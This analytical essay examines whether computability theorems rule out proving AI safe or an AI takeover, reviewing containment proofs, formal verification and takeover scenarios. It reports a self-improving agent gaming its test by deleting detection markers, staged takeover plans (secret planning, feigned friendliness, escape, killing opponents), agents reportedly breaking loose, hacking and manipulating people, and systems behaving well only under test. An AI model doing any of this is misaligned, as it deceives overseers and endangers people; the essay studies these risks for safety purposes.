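Keeping weaker agents is useful because a change that lowers the score at first may make a later improvement possible. After 80 rounds, the best agents had improved considerably on two programming tests.

| Test | First agent | Best agent |
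|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, software problems from real projects | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Polyglot, tasks in several programming languages | 14.2% | 30.7% |

The agents improved their editing tools and learned to compare several attempted solutions, among other changes. They improved only the software around the underlying language model and did not retrain the model itself. The scores are also low by the standards of 2026. But the experiment shows that a program can repeatedly improve its own code without proving anything about that code.

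A system can improve its test score without getting better at the task. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues asked the machine to stop an agent from inventing the results of tools it had not used. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers used to detect invented results.

How far self-improvement could go depends on how quickly each gain leads to the next. Suppose *x* is an AI system's research ability. If *x* grows at a rate proportional to itself, the growth is exponential. If it grows at a rate proportional to x², as it might if better systems also found improvements more efficiently, then in suitable units x = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite at time t = 1. No real quantity becomes infinite, and Genewein and colleagues expect shortages and diminishing returns to bend such a curve into an S-shape well before that point, but nobody knows at what level of ability it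 would bend.

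## Do the same theorems show that AI cannot be proved safe?

Keller uses the diagonal argument to dismiss fears of an AI takeover. Others start from the halting theorem, which rests on the same argument, and reach almost the opposite conclusion, that nobody can ever prove an advanced AI harmless. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), who survey dozens of such theorems in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude that the ones about the limits of deduction rule out 100% guarantees of security.

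### The harm detector

Suppose that someone had a perfect harm detector. Given any program and any input, it would always answer correctly whether running the program on that input will harm people. Now take any program *T* and input *I*, and write a new program that does the following:

1. Run *T* on *I*, cut off from the outside world.
2. If that run finishes, carry out a harmful act.

The first step cannot hurt anyone, because *T* only computes. The new program therefore does harm exactly when *T* stops on *I*, so the detector's answer would reveal whether *T* stops. No algorithm can determine this for every program and input, so no algorithm can be a perfect harm detector.

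Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) published this proof in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*. They define containment as a control procedure that blocks a program if it would harm people and allows it otherwise. This would require a perfect harm detector, which no algorithm can be. They also assume that a superintelligence could run any program it received as input, and that at least one of its available instructions is harmful. Under these assumptions, no algorithm can decide for every input whether even a single machine would cause harm.

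The theorem is correct, but its proof does not depend on the second step being harmful. If that step played the national anthem instead, the same proof would show that no algorithm can recognise every program that plays the anthem. All the difficulty comes from the first step, where the program waits for an arbitrary computation to finish, and few real programs begin that way.

The assumption about a single machine is also one that engineers can avoid. A machine that runs any program, including one that tells it to do harm, is plainly unsafe for some inputs, and nobody needs a detector to find that out. Web browsers run code from strangers' websites all day without working out what the code will eventually do. They simply give it no instruction for deleting the files on the user's disk. (Browsers have bugs, so this protection sometimes fails, but not because of the halting theorem.)

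### Blocking without predicting

Containment in this sense requires the controller to allow *every* harmless program. A controller that blocks everything is safe but useless. A better one allows only programs it can prove harmless. It never lets a harmful program through, but it blocks some harmless ones.

Any set of rules that never certifies a harmful program must leave out some harmless ones. We can list all harmful programs by running every program on every input in parallel and noting each one that commits a harmful act. If a set of rules certified all the harmless programs and no others, we could list those too. We could then classify any program by waiting for it to appear on one of the lists, which would give us a perfect harm detector, and that is impossible. The rules must in fact leave out infinitely many harmless programs, since we could add a finite number by hand. The title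 of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states this limit exactly, if we read "every" literally.

A controller can also watch a program while it runs and stop it just before a harmful act. In the construction above, the controller doesn't need to know whether *T* will ever finish, because it can block the second step if the program gets that far. It does have to recognise the harmful act in time, but this difficulty is unrelated to the halting problem. An instruction to delete a file is easy to recognise, while a friendly email that will lead its reader to do something terrible a month later is very hard to recognise as harmful.

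Alfonseca and colleagues expect any method for deciding whether a machine is harmful to have, at best, a small but nonzero error rate. A controller that may block when in doubt can limit its errors to blocking harmless machines. They also point out that people use smartphones every day without any proof that an app won't set off a catastrophe. They doubt that the same confidence is justified for a superintelligence, but accept that computability theory cannot settle this.

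Alfonseca and colleagues use busy beavers to show how hard it is to inspect even tiny programs. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that, among all machines with the same number of states, leaves the most symbols on its tape before stopping. No algorithm can identify the busy beavers for every number of states. The five-state case was still unsettled when they wrote, because about 40 machines seemed to run forever but nobody had proved that they did. An online collaboration settled them all in 2024, completing decades of work on five-state machines. Its computer-checked proof shows that no five-state machine that stops runs for more than 47,176,870 steps, the number taken by a machine discovered in 1989.

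### Systems that are safe, trusted and general

Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove a different kind of conflict in *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*. They use three strict definitions:

- A system is *safe* if it never makes a false claim. It may answer "don't know".
- A system is *trusted* if people assume that it is safe.
- A system is an *AGI* if it has some chance of solving every problem for which a person has a provably correct solution.

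They prove that no system can be all three. In the simplest case, the system *A* always gives an answer, and always the same answer to the same question. We can then write a program *G* that does the following:

1. Run *A* on the question "Does *G* stop?"
2. If *A* answers "yes", loop forever.
3. If *A* answers anything else, stop.

If *A* answered "yes", *G* would loop forever and the answer would be false. A safe system therefore does not answer "yes", so *G* stops. Anyone who trusts *A* can follow this short proof and solve the problem, but *A* can never output the right answer. *A* is therefore not an AGI by the third definition.

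Unlike most results in this field, this one has a version that applies to computers with limited time. For any number of steps, there is a program that a person can prove, in a few lines, will still be running after that many steps. A safe and trusted system must answer "don't know" about this program unless it spends nearly that many steps on the question. Panigrahy and Sharan also relax the definition of safety to let a system state probabilities that are wrong by up to 25 percentage points. If such a system always stops, it always abstains on some program that provably stops with a probability of at least 99%.

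The proofs are valid, but their definitions differ greatly from the usual meanings of the words. "Safe" here refers to whether what a system says is true, not whether it causes harm. A system that accurately explained how to make nerve gas would count as safe, while one that got the date of a battle wrong would not.

People also fail the definition of AGI. Suppose a program prompts a mathematician, Maria, to say whether it will stop. It loops forever if she types "yes", and stops if she types anything else or types nothing for a minute. If Maria never makes false claims, the program will stop, and a colleague who trusts her can prove it. But Maria cannot give the right answer herself if she can only answer by typing. A truthful, trusted person therefore has the same kind of gap as the machine.

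Panigrahy and Sharan do not claim that people are superior in general, and they note that a safe, trusted system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. A second AI system could also solve the problem that *A* cannot, though it could not solve a similar problem about itself.

### Certifying an AGI

Alfonseca and colleagues add that, by Rice's theorem, people might be unable to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. Majumdar similarly concludes from Rice's theorem that no program can certify AGI. Such a program would take the description of any agent and always answer yes or no, with yes exactly when the agent is an AGI relative to the chosen tasks, scoring and resources.

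This proof has a gap. Majumdar considers only agents that stay within a resource budget, while Rice's theorem is about all programs. The usual proof of Rice's theorem builds a program that first runs an arbitrary computation, which could exceed any budget. If the budget allows a fixed number of steps, an agent can read only a limited amount of input, so an examiner could in principle list everything the agent might do. The question would then be decidable, though the list would be far too long to check in practice.

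Majumdar's observation about guarantees is more useful in practice. A claim that a general system is safe needs to specify the tasks, disturbances and resources it covers, much as a lift's certificate states a maximum load.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

In the June 2026 paper, Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can check one fixed, finite system, although the search may take impossibly long. But Gumbau Mezquita argues that this does not help with an AGI that rewrites its own code, because a safety proof for one version may not hold for the next.

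The argument represents self-modification as an algorithm Φ, which takes any program and returns its successor. A change preserves a program's safety status if the program and its successor are both safe or both unsafe. Gumbau Mezquita proves that no algorithm can decide, for all programs, whether Φ preserves their status, under these conditions:

- What the successor computes depends only on what the original program computes.
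- Φ turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.
- A program that never produces any output counts as unsafe, and so does its successor.

The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property "Φ preserves this program's safety status" rather than to safety itself. Under these conditions, it is a non-trivial property of the function the program computes, so no algorithm can decide it for all programs.

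Gumbau Mezquita infers that no algorithm can tell whether a program *already known to be safe* will remain safe after the next change, but an example in the same paper shows that this does not follow. There, a program is "safe" if it always stops, and the change Φ makes it run forever on every input except 0. Φ therefore makes every safe program unsafe, so "it will become unsafe" is always the correct prediction for a program known to be safe. The theorem holds in this case only because no algorithm can tell which programs are safe before the change.

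The inference does hold for some other kinds of change. Suppose Φ treats a program's output for input 0 as the code of a second program, and the successor must run that second program on its own code before answering anything. Whether a safe program remains safe then depends on whether an arbitrary program stops. But a developer has no reason to allow changes of this kind.

Gumbau Mezquita also infers that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting certificate. A counterexample is a chess program that keeps rewriting the part that chooses its moves but cannot alter a small outer layer. If the inner part proposes an illegal move, or no move within a minute, the outer layer plays the first legal move on a list. Every future version will therefore play only legal moves, however much its style changes.

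*Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that sufficiently powerful AI models will behave in "irreducible and unpredictable" ways. Such models could still stay within a proven limit. Gumbau Mezquita grants that the theorem does not apply if the changes a system may make to itself are restricted, though the system then loses some capacity for self-improvement.

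Gumbau Mezquita argues that any supervisor able to audit an AGI must itself be an AGI, so it would need its own supervisor, and so on forever. But checking a proof can be far easier than finding one. Lean's kernel is a small program with no general intelligence, yet it accepted the November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a library of about 17 million lines that the Lean community blog has certified. A developer could similarly require an AI to prove that an action is safe before taking it. Gumbau Mezquita objects that this would block safe actions whose proofs are too long, but any cautious controller has to block some safe actions.

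The paper also proves that a system can pass any test of finitely many inputs and still misbehave on all the others, which is a good reason not to rely on tests alone. But the proof covers only verifiers that judge a system by its observed behaviour, and a verifier that reads the code can do better. For example, one line of algebra proves that a program that doubles whole numbers outputs an even number for every input, including the infinitely many that nobody has tried.

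### Traits that Rice's theorem does not cover

Fox (2024) argues in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that many traits people want in a machine depend partly on how its program works, which Rice's theorem does not cover.

A program's safety can depend on its speed as well as the function it computes. Fox imagines an autonomous school bus that has less than a second to choose between driving off a cliff, hitting a cyclist and hitting a car. A program that picks the best option a minute later computes the same function as a fast one, but it is too slow to drive the bus safely. Safety can also depend on how a program uses its memory. A program could write a secret into memory, erase it, and then give a harmless answer, but anyone able to read the memory would learn the secret.

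Fox therefore rejects the claim that Rice's theorem makes superintelligence impossible to recognise, since a superintelligence would presumably have to be fast. Fox acknowledges that this is a conjecture. Fox also grants that whether a program is harmful remains undecidable if harm depends only on the program's outputs, and that some properties Rice's theorem doesn't cover are also undecidable.

Limiting a program's running time does not by itself remove the undecidability. Consider a program that reads a number *n*, runs another program *T* for *n* steps, and does something harmful if *T* has stopped by then. Each run is short relative to *n*, but some value of *n* leads to harm exactly when *T* eventually stops. No algorithm can therefore identify all the programs of this kind that are harmless for every *n*. Limiting the size of the input as well removes the undecidability, because only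 finitely many cases remain.

### Designs that engineers can check

Engineers do not have to judge arbitrary programs, since they choose what to build. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) propose starting with a finite set of components that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that provably preserve it. They also want every system to have a built-in guarantee that it will stop.

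They assume that a "judge" program can decide whether an output is acceptable for a given input. A standard neural network performs a fixed number of operations on an input of fixed length, so one could run it on every possible input and have the judge check each output. An input of *L* bits would require 2ᴸ checks. A black-and-white picture of only 28 by 28 pixels has 784 bits, which gives about 10²³⁶ possible inputs.

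A more practical option is to run the judge on each output as it arises and replace any it rejects with a default it accepts. The combined system then never produces an output the judge would reject, whatever the network does.

AI agents complicate this, because they run a model in a loop that might never end. Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces the whole system to stop after a set number of steps. They stress that stopping makes it possible to decide whether a system is safe, but does not make it safe. Deciding this also requires a limit on the inputs, as the program that reads *n* shows.

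Gumbau Mezquita replies that a certificate for one finite system does not extend to all finite systems, and that no algorithm can certify a property across all of them. That is true, but developers only need to certify the systems they deploy, and to certify them again after each upgrade that the old proof does not cover.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program meets its specification, works for restricted programs such as those used to schedule trains. They think it cannot help with superintelligence, which they expect to be written in a general-purpose programming language and to take the state of the world as its input.

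Some programs can be proved correct even though they are written in a language, such as C, that can express any algorithm. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues completed a computer-checked proof that seL4, the core of an operating system, written in about 8,700 lines of C, does what its specification requires. The proof implies that seL4 never crashes and that every request to it finishes, provided that the hardware, the compiler and a few other parts work correctly. No algorithm can decide such properties for all programs, but Klein and colleagues needed to prove them for only one, which they had designed with the proof in mind. The proof took about 20 person-years.

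A more serious obstacle to proving AI safe is that its input is the world. The seL4 proof covers what seL4 does with a computer's memory, but it doesn't cover how people use the computer.

Computability theory thus rules out a general safety test for arbitrary programs, but no theorem prevents engineers from verifying designs they choose themselves. Fox quotes the AI researcher Stuart Russell, who wrote that if we had to control a highly intelligent machine that someone else had already built, "we would be toast". Fox worries, though, that developers understand modern neural networks so poorly that the networks might as well have been built by someone else.

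### Can a large neural network be such a design?

Many neural networks consist largely of simple units that output their input if it is positive and 0 if it is not. Here is a network with two such units:

f(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 1)

To prove that its output is always between 0 and 1, we only have to consider which units are active.

| Input | First unit | Second unit | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
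| Below 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| From 0 to 1 | x | 0 | x |
| Above 1 | x | x − 1 | 1 |

Three cases cover infinitely many inputs. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues used a much more efficient version of this idea on networks for preventing aircraft collisions. Each network had 300 units, so there were up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, but their program could rule out most of them without examining each one. It proved some safety properties and found inputs that violated others.

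So it is possible in principle to prove things about neural networks, but the amount of work is a problem. Katz and colleagues showed that checking such networks is NP-hard, and in the worst case each extra unit doubles the number of combinations. A large language model has millions of units. As with the travelling salesman problem, the worst case need not be the typical one, and developers may be able to train networks that are easier to check. But verifying a whole large model would take far more work than anything Katz and colleagues attempted.

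Stating what to prove may be even harder. The collision-avoidance properties concerned distances, angles and speeds. Nobody has an equally exact definition of "never helps anyone to build a weapon", partly because the same chemistry lesson can be harmless or dangerous depending on who reads it. Melo and colleagues take the judge as given, and call defining it the main difficulty in practice. Developers already use trained classifiers to screen the outputs of language models, but these classifiers make mistakes, so passing their checks proves little about safety. The Riemann proof, which Levent Alpöge found with Claude, is far longer than the roughly 200,000 lines that seL4 needed. AI may therefore make proofs much easier to produce, but developers would still need an exact definition of what to prove.

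Developers can sometimes avoid the problem by verifying a small program around the network. Suppose that a neural network sets the dose for an insulin pump, and a few lines of ordinary code cap the dose at a fixed maximum. Engineers don't need to know anything about the network to prove that the pump never exceeds the cap. But a dose below the cap can still be dangerous for a patient who has skipped lunch.

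## What would a computability limit show about an AI takeover?

An AI that nobody can prove safe may still be too weak to do much harm. In *Artificial, But Not Intelligent*, Keller argues that conventional AI will not lead to superintelligence or an AGI takeover because every learning algorithm has blind spots. Whether the takeover conclusion follows depends on whether those blind spots affect anything a takeover would require.

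### What the takeover scenarios assume

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the worry its best-known form in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to one of its chapters, outlines a possible takeover in four phases:

1. Researchers build a "seed AI" that becomes more and more helpful at improving itself.
2. The AI becomes the main force behind its own improvement and may gain any important abilities it still lacks.
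3. It makes a long-term plan in secret, pretends to be friendly, and escapes human control if it needs to.
4. It carries out the plan openly, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove opposition.

Bostrom lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technology research, making money and improving its own intelligence. An ability counts as a superpower only if it far exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined.

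In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a less dramatic route. His argument has six premises: (1) people will be able to build AI systems that plan and understand power; (2) they will have strong incentives to do so; (3) systems that never seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than systems that do but look attractive anyway; (4) some of these power-seeking systems will cause great damage, say over a trillion dollars' worth; (5) some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power; and (6) that loss will be an existential catastrophe. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), these systems would have to outperform the best humans only on *some* set of tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. No single system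 has to plan the takeover, since the actions of many uncoordinated systems could add up to one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superhuman AI would kill everyone. Both also contributed to *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), which argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that these would be the wrong goals if it were built with anything like current methods, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. Bensinger and colleagues think a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

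AI takeover scenarios rely on roughly six practical abilities. Most of these resemble problems that no algorithm can solve in every case, but a takeover requires much less than solving every case.

| Ability | What no algorithm can do in every case | What a takeover would need |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Find out whether a goal is reachable in any given simulated world | Plans that work better than the opponents' plans |
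| Writing software | Write a correct program for every exact description of a task | Programs for particular jobs |
| Breaking into computers | Find out whether any given program has a flaw | A usable flaw in each system that matters |
| Persuasion | Predict how any given program will respond to a message | Success with enough people |
| Running copies | No such problem, since a short program can copy any file | Computers to run the copies on |
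| Gaining resources | Find the most profitable strategy in every simulated market | Enough money and computing power, earned or stolen |

People already do everything in the right-hand column except copy themselves, though not on the scale of a takeover. AI systems do some of it too. In 2026, according to Genewein and colleagues, they moved a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. They also found, confirmed and drafted repairs for nearly a thousand flaws in Linux that would let an ordinary user gain greater control of a machine. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated company network in every completed run, with their safeguards switched off and nobody defending the network.

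Computability theory favours the attacker here, if anyone. With unlimited time, an attacker who tries every input in parallel can always find a flaw if there is one, while a defender cannot always find out that there are none. (Real attackers and defenders have limited time, and a defender can choose a program that is easier to check.)

### Every algorithm fails at something

Applied to learning algorithms, the listing theorem implies that for every algorithm there is a task that it fails. To rule out a takeover, one needs to show that there is a task which a takeover requires and which every algorithm fails. With ∀ for "for every", ∃ for "there is", *A* for an algorithm and *t* for a task, the two claims are:

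- **What the theorem provides:** ∀A ∃t (A fails at t)
- **What the conclusion needs:** ∃t ∀A (a takeover requires t, and A fails at t)

The second claim does not follow from the first. Suppose a building has three doors, and a burglar has three keys.

| | Front door | Back door | Cellar door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key 1 | Fails | Opens | Opens |
| Key 2 | Opens | Fails | Opens |
| Key 3 | Opens | Opens | Fails |

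An AI could take over despite a computability limit. If a problem is undecidable, every algorithm fails on some instance of it, but for each instance there is some algorithm that gives the right answer. Even an AI limited to one algorithm could take over by a route that doesn't require solving the instances on which that algorithm fails.

Keller could reply that the whole bunch of keys corresponds to a larger algorithm, which must fail at some fourth door. That is true, but some key also opens the fourth door, because a blind spot is by definition a *computable* pattern. Some program computes it, and a learner that always returns that program gets it right. The diagonal argument therefore never produces a pattern that every algorithm misses.

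The halting problem is a single problem that every algorithm fails to solve, rather than a different problem for each algorithm. But a takeover does not require solving it. An attacker might need to know whether one particular program will stop, and can run it for an hour and switch to a different plan if it is still running.

There is also a general reason why computability theory cannot rule out a takeover. Suppose some strategy for taking control would succeed within 50 years, using digital messages and commands. The strategist can receive and send only finitely many of them in that time, so a program could store the whole strategy as a table. If any strategist could succeed this way, some algorithm could too.

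The table would be extremely large, and its existence doesn't give anyone a way to find it. The real difficulties in a takeover are therefore finding a good strategy in time and carrying it out against opposition.

Results about problems that take too long to solve are more relevant, but they mostly concern the hardest cases. *10 quick takes about AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that someone pursuing a goal may also be able to avoid such a problem. For example, a superintelligence that cannot break the cipher on a hard drive could trick the owner into typing the password.

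### A contest with people

An AI attempting a takeover would be competing against humans, who have limits too. Chess programs beat every human player without having solved chess, because they only have to make fewer serious mistakes than their opponents.

If Keller is right that people can do things no algorithm can, that ability would protect them from an AI takeover only if it helped them resist one. In his account, people can endlessly come up with new ideas that go beyond any fixed set of methods. That might decide a competition to prove theorems over a million years, but it is less obviously useful in a struggle that could be over in a month.

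Blind spots can still matter in a contest. Bensinger and colleagues point out that within a year, Go programs went from never beating a human professional to never losing to the best ones. Yet in 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, won 14 of 15 games against KataGo, one of the best Go programs. He slowly surrounded a group of its stones while drawing its play elsewhere on the board, a trick that a beginner would probably have noticed.

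This supports a weaker version of Keller's view, that a system can be superhuman overall and still have a weakness that people can exploit. But researchers found KataGo's weakness by using another program that played a huge number of games against it, and Pelrine then learned the trick. An AI attempting a takeover would be unlikely to give its opponents so many practice games. The researchers also didn't need the diagonal argument to find this weakness, and the argument gives no reason to expect that the next system's weakness will be as easy to exploit.

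A system could also take over without being generally intelligent in any strict sense. In Bostrom's account, an AI that was outstanding at AI research could build the social skills it lacked, and one with outstanding skills in only a few areas might not need the rest. In the discussion under the reading-group guide, one participant imagines a program that can only trade shares, but so well that it gains a large part of the world's wealth. Another replies that governments would close the stock markets long before that. The reply is plausible, because a narrow system has trouble with countermeasures outside its field, but its owners might not, and the program could leave them with enormous power.

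Keller's definitions make his conclusion sound more reassuring than it is. He reserves "AGI" for systems that are more than algorithms, so by definition conventional AI cannot lead to an "AGI takeover". His conclusion would still be true if an ordinary program gained lasting control over human affairs.

### What the limits do exclude

No algorithm can decide every statement of arithmetic or predict what every program will do, so an all-knowing AI is impossible. A simpler obstacle to perfect prediction is that an opponent who learns of a prediction can act against it. Suppose an AI predicts whether a guard will check the server room tonight, and the guard sees the prediction. The guard can prove it wrong by doing the opposite. The AI can avoid this by keeping the prediction secret, but secrecy doesn't help against a rival AI that has a copy of its code and enough computing power to work out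 the prediction. Two AIs therefore cannot each be certain of predicting the other in every situation, and in a world with several rival superintelligences, all of them would face surprises.

An AI in the real world also couldn't guarantee that a complicated plan would work. If a plan has ten steps and each has an independent 95% chance of success, the whole plan succeeds about 60% of the time. A roughly 40% chance of failure might deter an AI that stood to lose everything, but people have attempted coups with worse odds.

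A computability limit would count most against scenarios in which an AI works out a new technology by thought alone and gets it right the first time. In a 2022 essay, Yudkowsky sketched a takeover in which an AI orders custom proteins by email and persuades someone to mix them. The mixture builds microscopic machines, which spread around the world and kill everyone at the same moment.

To design such machines, the AI would have to predict how new molecules behave, and it could not calculate this exactly. The quantum state of a molecule assigns a number to every possible arrangement of its electrons. If we allow only ten positions in each direction, one electron has 1,000 possible positions, and the ten electrons of a water molecule have 10³⁰ possible arrangements. Chemists use approximations instead. These are often very good, but they can be wrong about a material that nobody has made, so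 the AI would probably have to experiment.

Experiments take time and are sometimes visible. If each one has a 2% chance of attracting attention, an AI that needs 100 of them has only about a 13% chance of staying unnoticed. In the discussion of *10 quick takes about AGI*, the post's author argues that a superintelligence could get extra trials and would need far fewer than people do. A commenter replies that the harder a takeover is, the easier it is to control. They could both be right. The need for experiments doesn't prevent a takeover, but it gives people some chance of noticing one that would otherwise be sudden and invisible. That need comes from a lack of data and the amount of computation required, not from the halting problem.

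### Could an AI lock in its values?

One worry about an AI takeover is lock-in, in which one set of values or rulers remains in place for a very long time. Keller argues that an AGI could not lock in its values forever, because the outside process that makes it more than an algorithm would keep changing it, much as mutation changes organisms.

Even if this is right about AGI, mutation does not imply that everything changes. Histone H4, a protein that DNA winds around, is a chain of 102 amino acids in both peas and cows. Only two of them differ, although the ancestors of peas and cows separated more than a billion years ago. Mutations in this protein keep occurring, but nearly all of them harm the organism, so they die out. An AGI could similarly change its methods constantly while some process removed any change to its values. If those values were bad, they would be a disaster even if they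 lasted only 10,000 years.

Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman make the opposite case in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). They argue that AGI would make it possible to keep even complex values stable for extremely long periods, and that an institution built on it could be so stable that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action by intelligent beings could interrupt it. Their argument has three technical parts:

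- Digital systems can store a wide range of complex values.
- Error correction can keep the stored data accurate.
- Copies in many places can survive a disaster that destroys some of them.

Error correction is very effective. Suppose each stored bit has a 1 in 1,000 chance of flipping in a year, independently of the others. Once a year, a program compares the copies of each bit and resets them to the majority value. A bit is lost only if more than half of its copies flip in the same year.

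| Number of copies | Chance of losing a given bit in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | About 3 in a million |
| 5 | About 1 in 100 million |
| 21 | About 3.5 × 10⁻²⁸ |

With 21 copies, a file of a billion bits would have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of losing even one bit in a billion years. This assumes that the copies fail independently, which is why it matters to keep them in different places.

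This protects a file, but a file of values has no effect until some system interprets it. A system that keeps learning might come to interpret the same words differently, as judges have with constitutions whose text stayed the same. If an AI's goals were spread through everything it had learned, there might be no separate file to protect. One answer is to store a copy of the whole system. A later version could then run the original to settle doubtful cases.

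The original might still face situations it was never designed for, and it could be wrong about the effects of its decisions. Error correction keeps the stored bits the same, but the same bits can have different consequences as the world changes. So stable storage doesn't prove that lock-in would work, but it removes the obstacle Keller relies on, that the values must drift because the machine does.

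Keller's distinction between AGI and conventional AI creates a further difficulty for him. If an ordinary algorithm cannot develop, as he claims, it could hold values fixed. An AGI that expected to change could write its present values into a conventional program and give that program the means to enforce them.

A human government could do the same without any AGI. It could use conventional AI to read everyone's messages, identify protest organisers and direct armed drones, all of which are narrow tasks by Keller's standard. A regime that relies on soldiers and police has to keep enough of them loyal. Many dictators have fallen when their troops refused to shoot, a risk that machines following fixed rules would remove.

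Keller partly anticipates this. In a note, he writes that bad values can really become locked in through the accumulation of power, which reinforces itself by political, military and economic means. He therefore regards lock-in as a problem of power and uncontrolled economic growth, unconnected to AGI. He is right that people can concentrate power without AGI, a point missed by scenarios that consider only the machine's own goals. But this is no reason to worry less about AI, since conventional AI could help a small group gain and keep power.

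### Is an uncontrollable AGI reassuring?

Keller also argues that an AGI would be uncontrollable, because it could develop away from the tasks its users intended, and he concludes that its usefulness is questionable. Someone worried about a takeover could accept both claims, since they fear an AI that nobody can control.

A computability limit would be reassuring if it meant that nobody would build or use dangerous systems. Carlsmith agrees that people are unlikely to deploy a system that obviously fails to do what they want. But he worries about systems that perform very well in testing and misbehave only later, in circumstances the tests did not cover.

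To show why people might use such AI systems anyway, Carlsmith imagines that scientists have bred chimpanzees far more intelligent than humans. The chimps live in a laboratory and design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. They have no particular wish to help people, and would take power if that got them more food. Even if everyone knew this, there would be strong pressure to use the chimps during a pandemic, and politicians who refused their help would lose to rivals who accepted it. As people relied on the chimps for more, the chimps would get more chances to take power.

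Competition makes this worse, because a cautious developer may fall behind a careless one. The more developers there are, the more likely it is that at least one is careless. A system that wanted to be deployed would also have a reason to behave well during tests. Carlsmith notes, however, that drug companies compete intensely and their safety standards have not generally collapsed. Regulation, legal liability and the market may be the reason, and could also work for AI.

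An AGI that nobody could control would not necessarily be powerful enough to take over. Random changes might even make a takeover less likely, because an AGI could abandon its plan halfway through. But if many systems were changing in this way, those that happened to acquire computers and copy themselves would become more common. Mutation produced effective competitors in nature in the same way, without any organism controlling the process.

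Loss of control also does not require the kind of AGI that Keller has in mind. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that AI agents began to break loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, soon reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. It says that groups of agents worked together to cheat on tasks and gain resources, and it mentions a similar incident at Anthropic in which an AI manipulated people. Yudkowsky and Soares are campaigning against the development of such systems, but OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that the agents attacked, have also published their own accounts. The agents did not take over the world, but they were conventional AI, which should have been controllable by Keller's reasoning.

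### Better reasons for doubt

Someone who thinks a takeover unlikely has stronger arguments than computability theory. One concerns how fast the world can change. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they argue that the pace of change will depend more on people and organisations than on AI's abilities. For example, AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials would still take years unless someone also reformed them. Kapoor and colleagues think many AI executives and some of the industry's strongest critics ignore such bottlenecks.

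This is a good objection to scenarios in which an AI gains power because everyone quickly hands it important work. It is weaker against theft and sabotage, because a hacker doesn't have to wait for the victim's organisation to adapt. Resilience may therefore matter more than slow adoption, and Kapoor and colleagues call it the most neglected defence against AI risks. For example, a hospital that can run on paper for a week is harder to blackmail, whether the attacker is a person or an AI.

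Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. A takeover would be about as open-ended as a task can be. An AI can quickly check a proof or try a password, but it has no test for whether a ten-year plan for deceiving governments is any good, and it couldn't practise on thousands of real governments. The gap could close, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests with newer models, so it is better evidence about the systems of 2026 than about later ones. Landgrebe and Smith argue that machines cannot cope with constantly changing environments. If they are right, the gap would be permanent.

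An AI also depends on physical infrastructure that people maintain. Even an AI that controlled every computer in the world would need power stations, replacement chips and someone to repair the cooling. If it killed or antagonised the people who do this work before robots could replace them, it would soon fail. It could pay people to keep working or threaten them if they stopped, but it would then need their cooperation for a long time, which would give them many chances to resist.

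Other sceptics object to the picture of AI as a rival to humanity. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) groups AI with electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal without becoming anything like a separate species. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi's *AI as Social Technology* (2026) traces the takeover picture to the science fiction of the 1990s, especially the work of Vernor Vinge. That origin is weak evidence against the picture, since an idea from a novel can still be true. The paper makes a stronger objection when it claims that even AGI would not make a truly post-human bureaucracy possible. Ruling a society takes organisation as well as intelligence, and an AI that seized power would inherit the problems of running large organisations.

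The computer scientist Ernest Davis questions the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom argues that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity let humans dominate other animals. Davis replies, in a review that *Superintelligence 8* quotes, that much larger increases earlier in evolution had no such effect. A superintelligence might be to us as a human is to a mouse, or it might be more like an elephant, which is far cleverer than a mouse but does not rule mice.

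Participants in the reading group suggest, as an explanation, that humans became powerful by accumulating knowledge over many generations, not by raw intelligence alone. That would support Davis's argument if an AI had to start from nothing, as early humans did. But language models begin with much of what people have written, and can pass what they learn to other copies far faster than people can teach their children.

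The premise about goals is also uncertain. If developers find training methods that reliably give AI systems acceptable goals, a system able to take over might not aim to. Carlsmith expects that if advanced systems learn to deceive people, simpler ones will probably do so first and less skilfully, which would give developers some warning. Other AI systems might help to detect the deception. He also warns that success in catching unskilled deception may not carry over to skilled deception.
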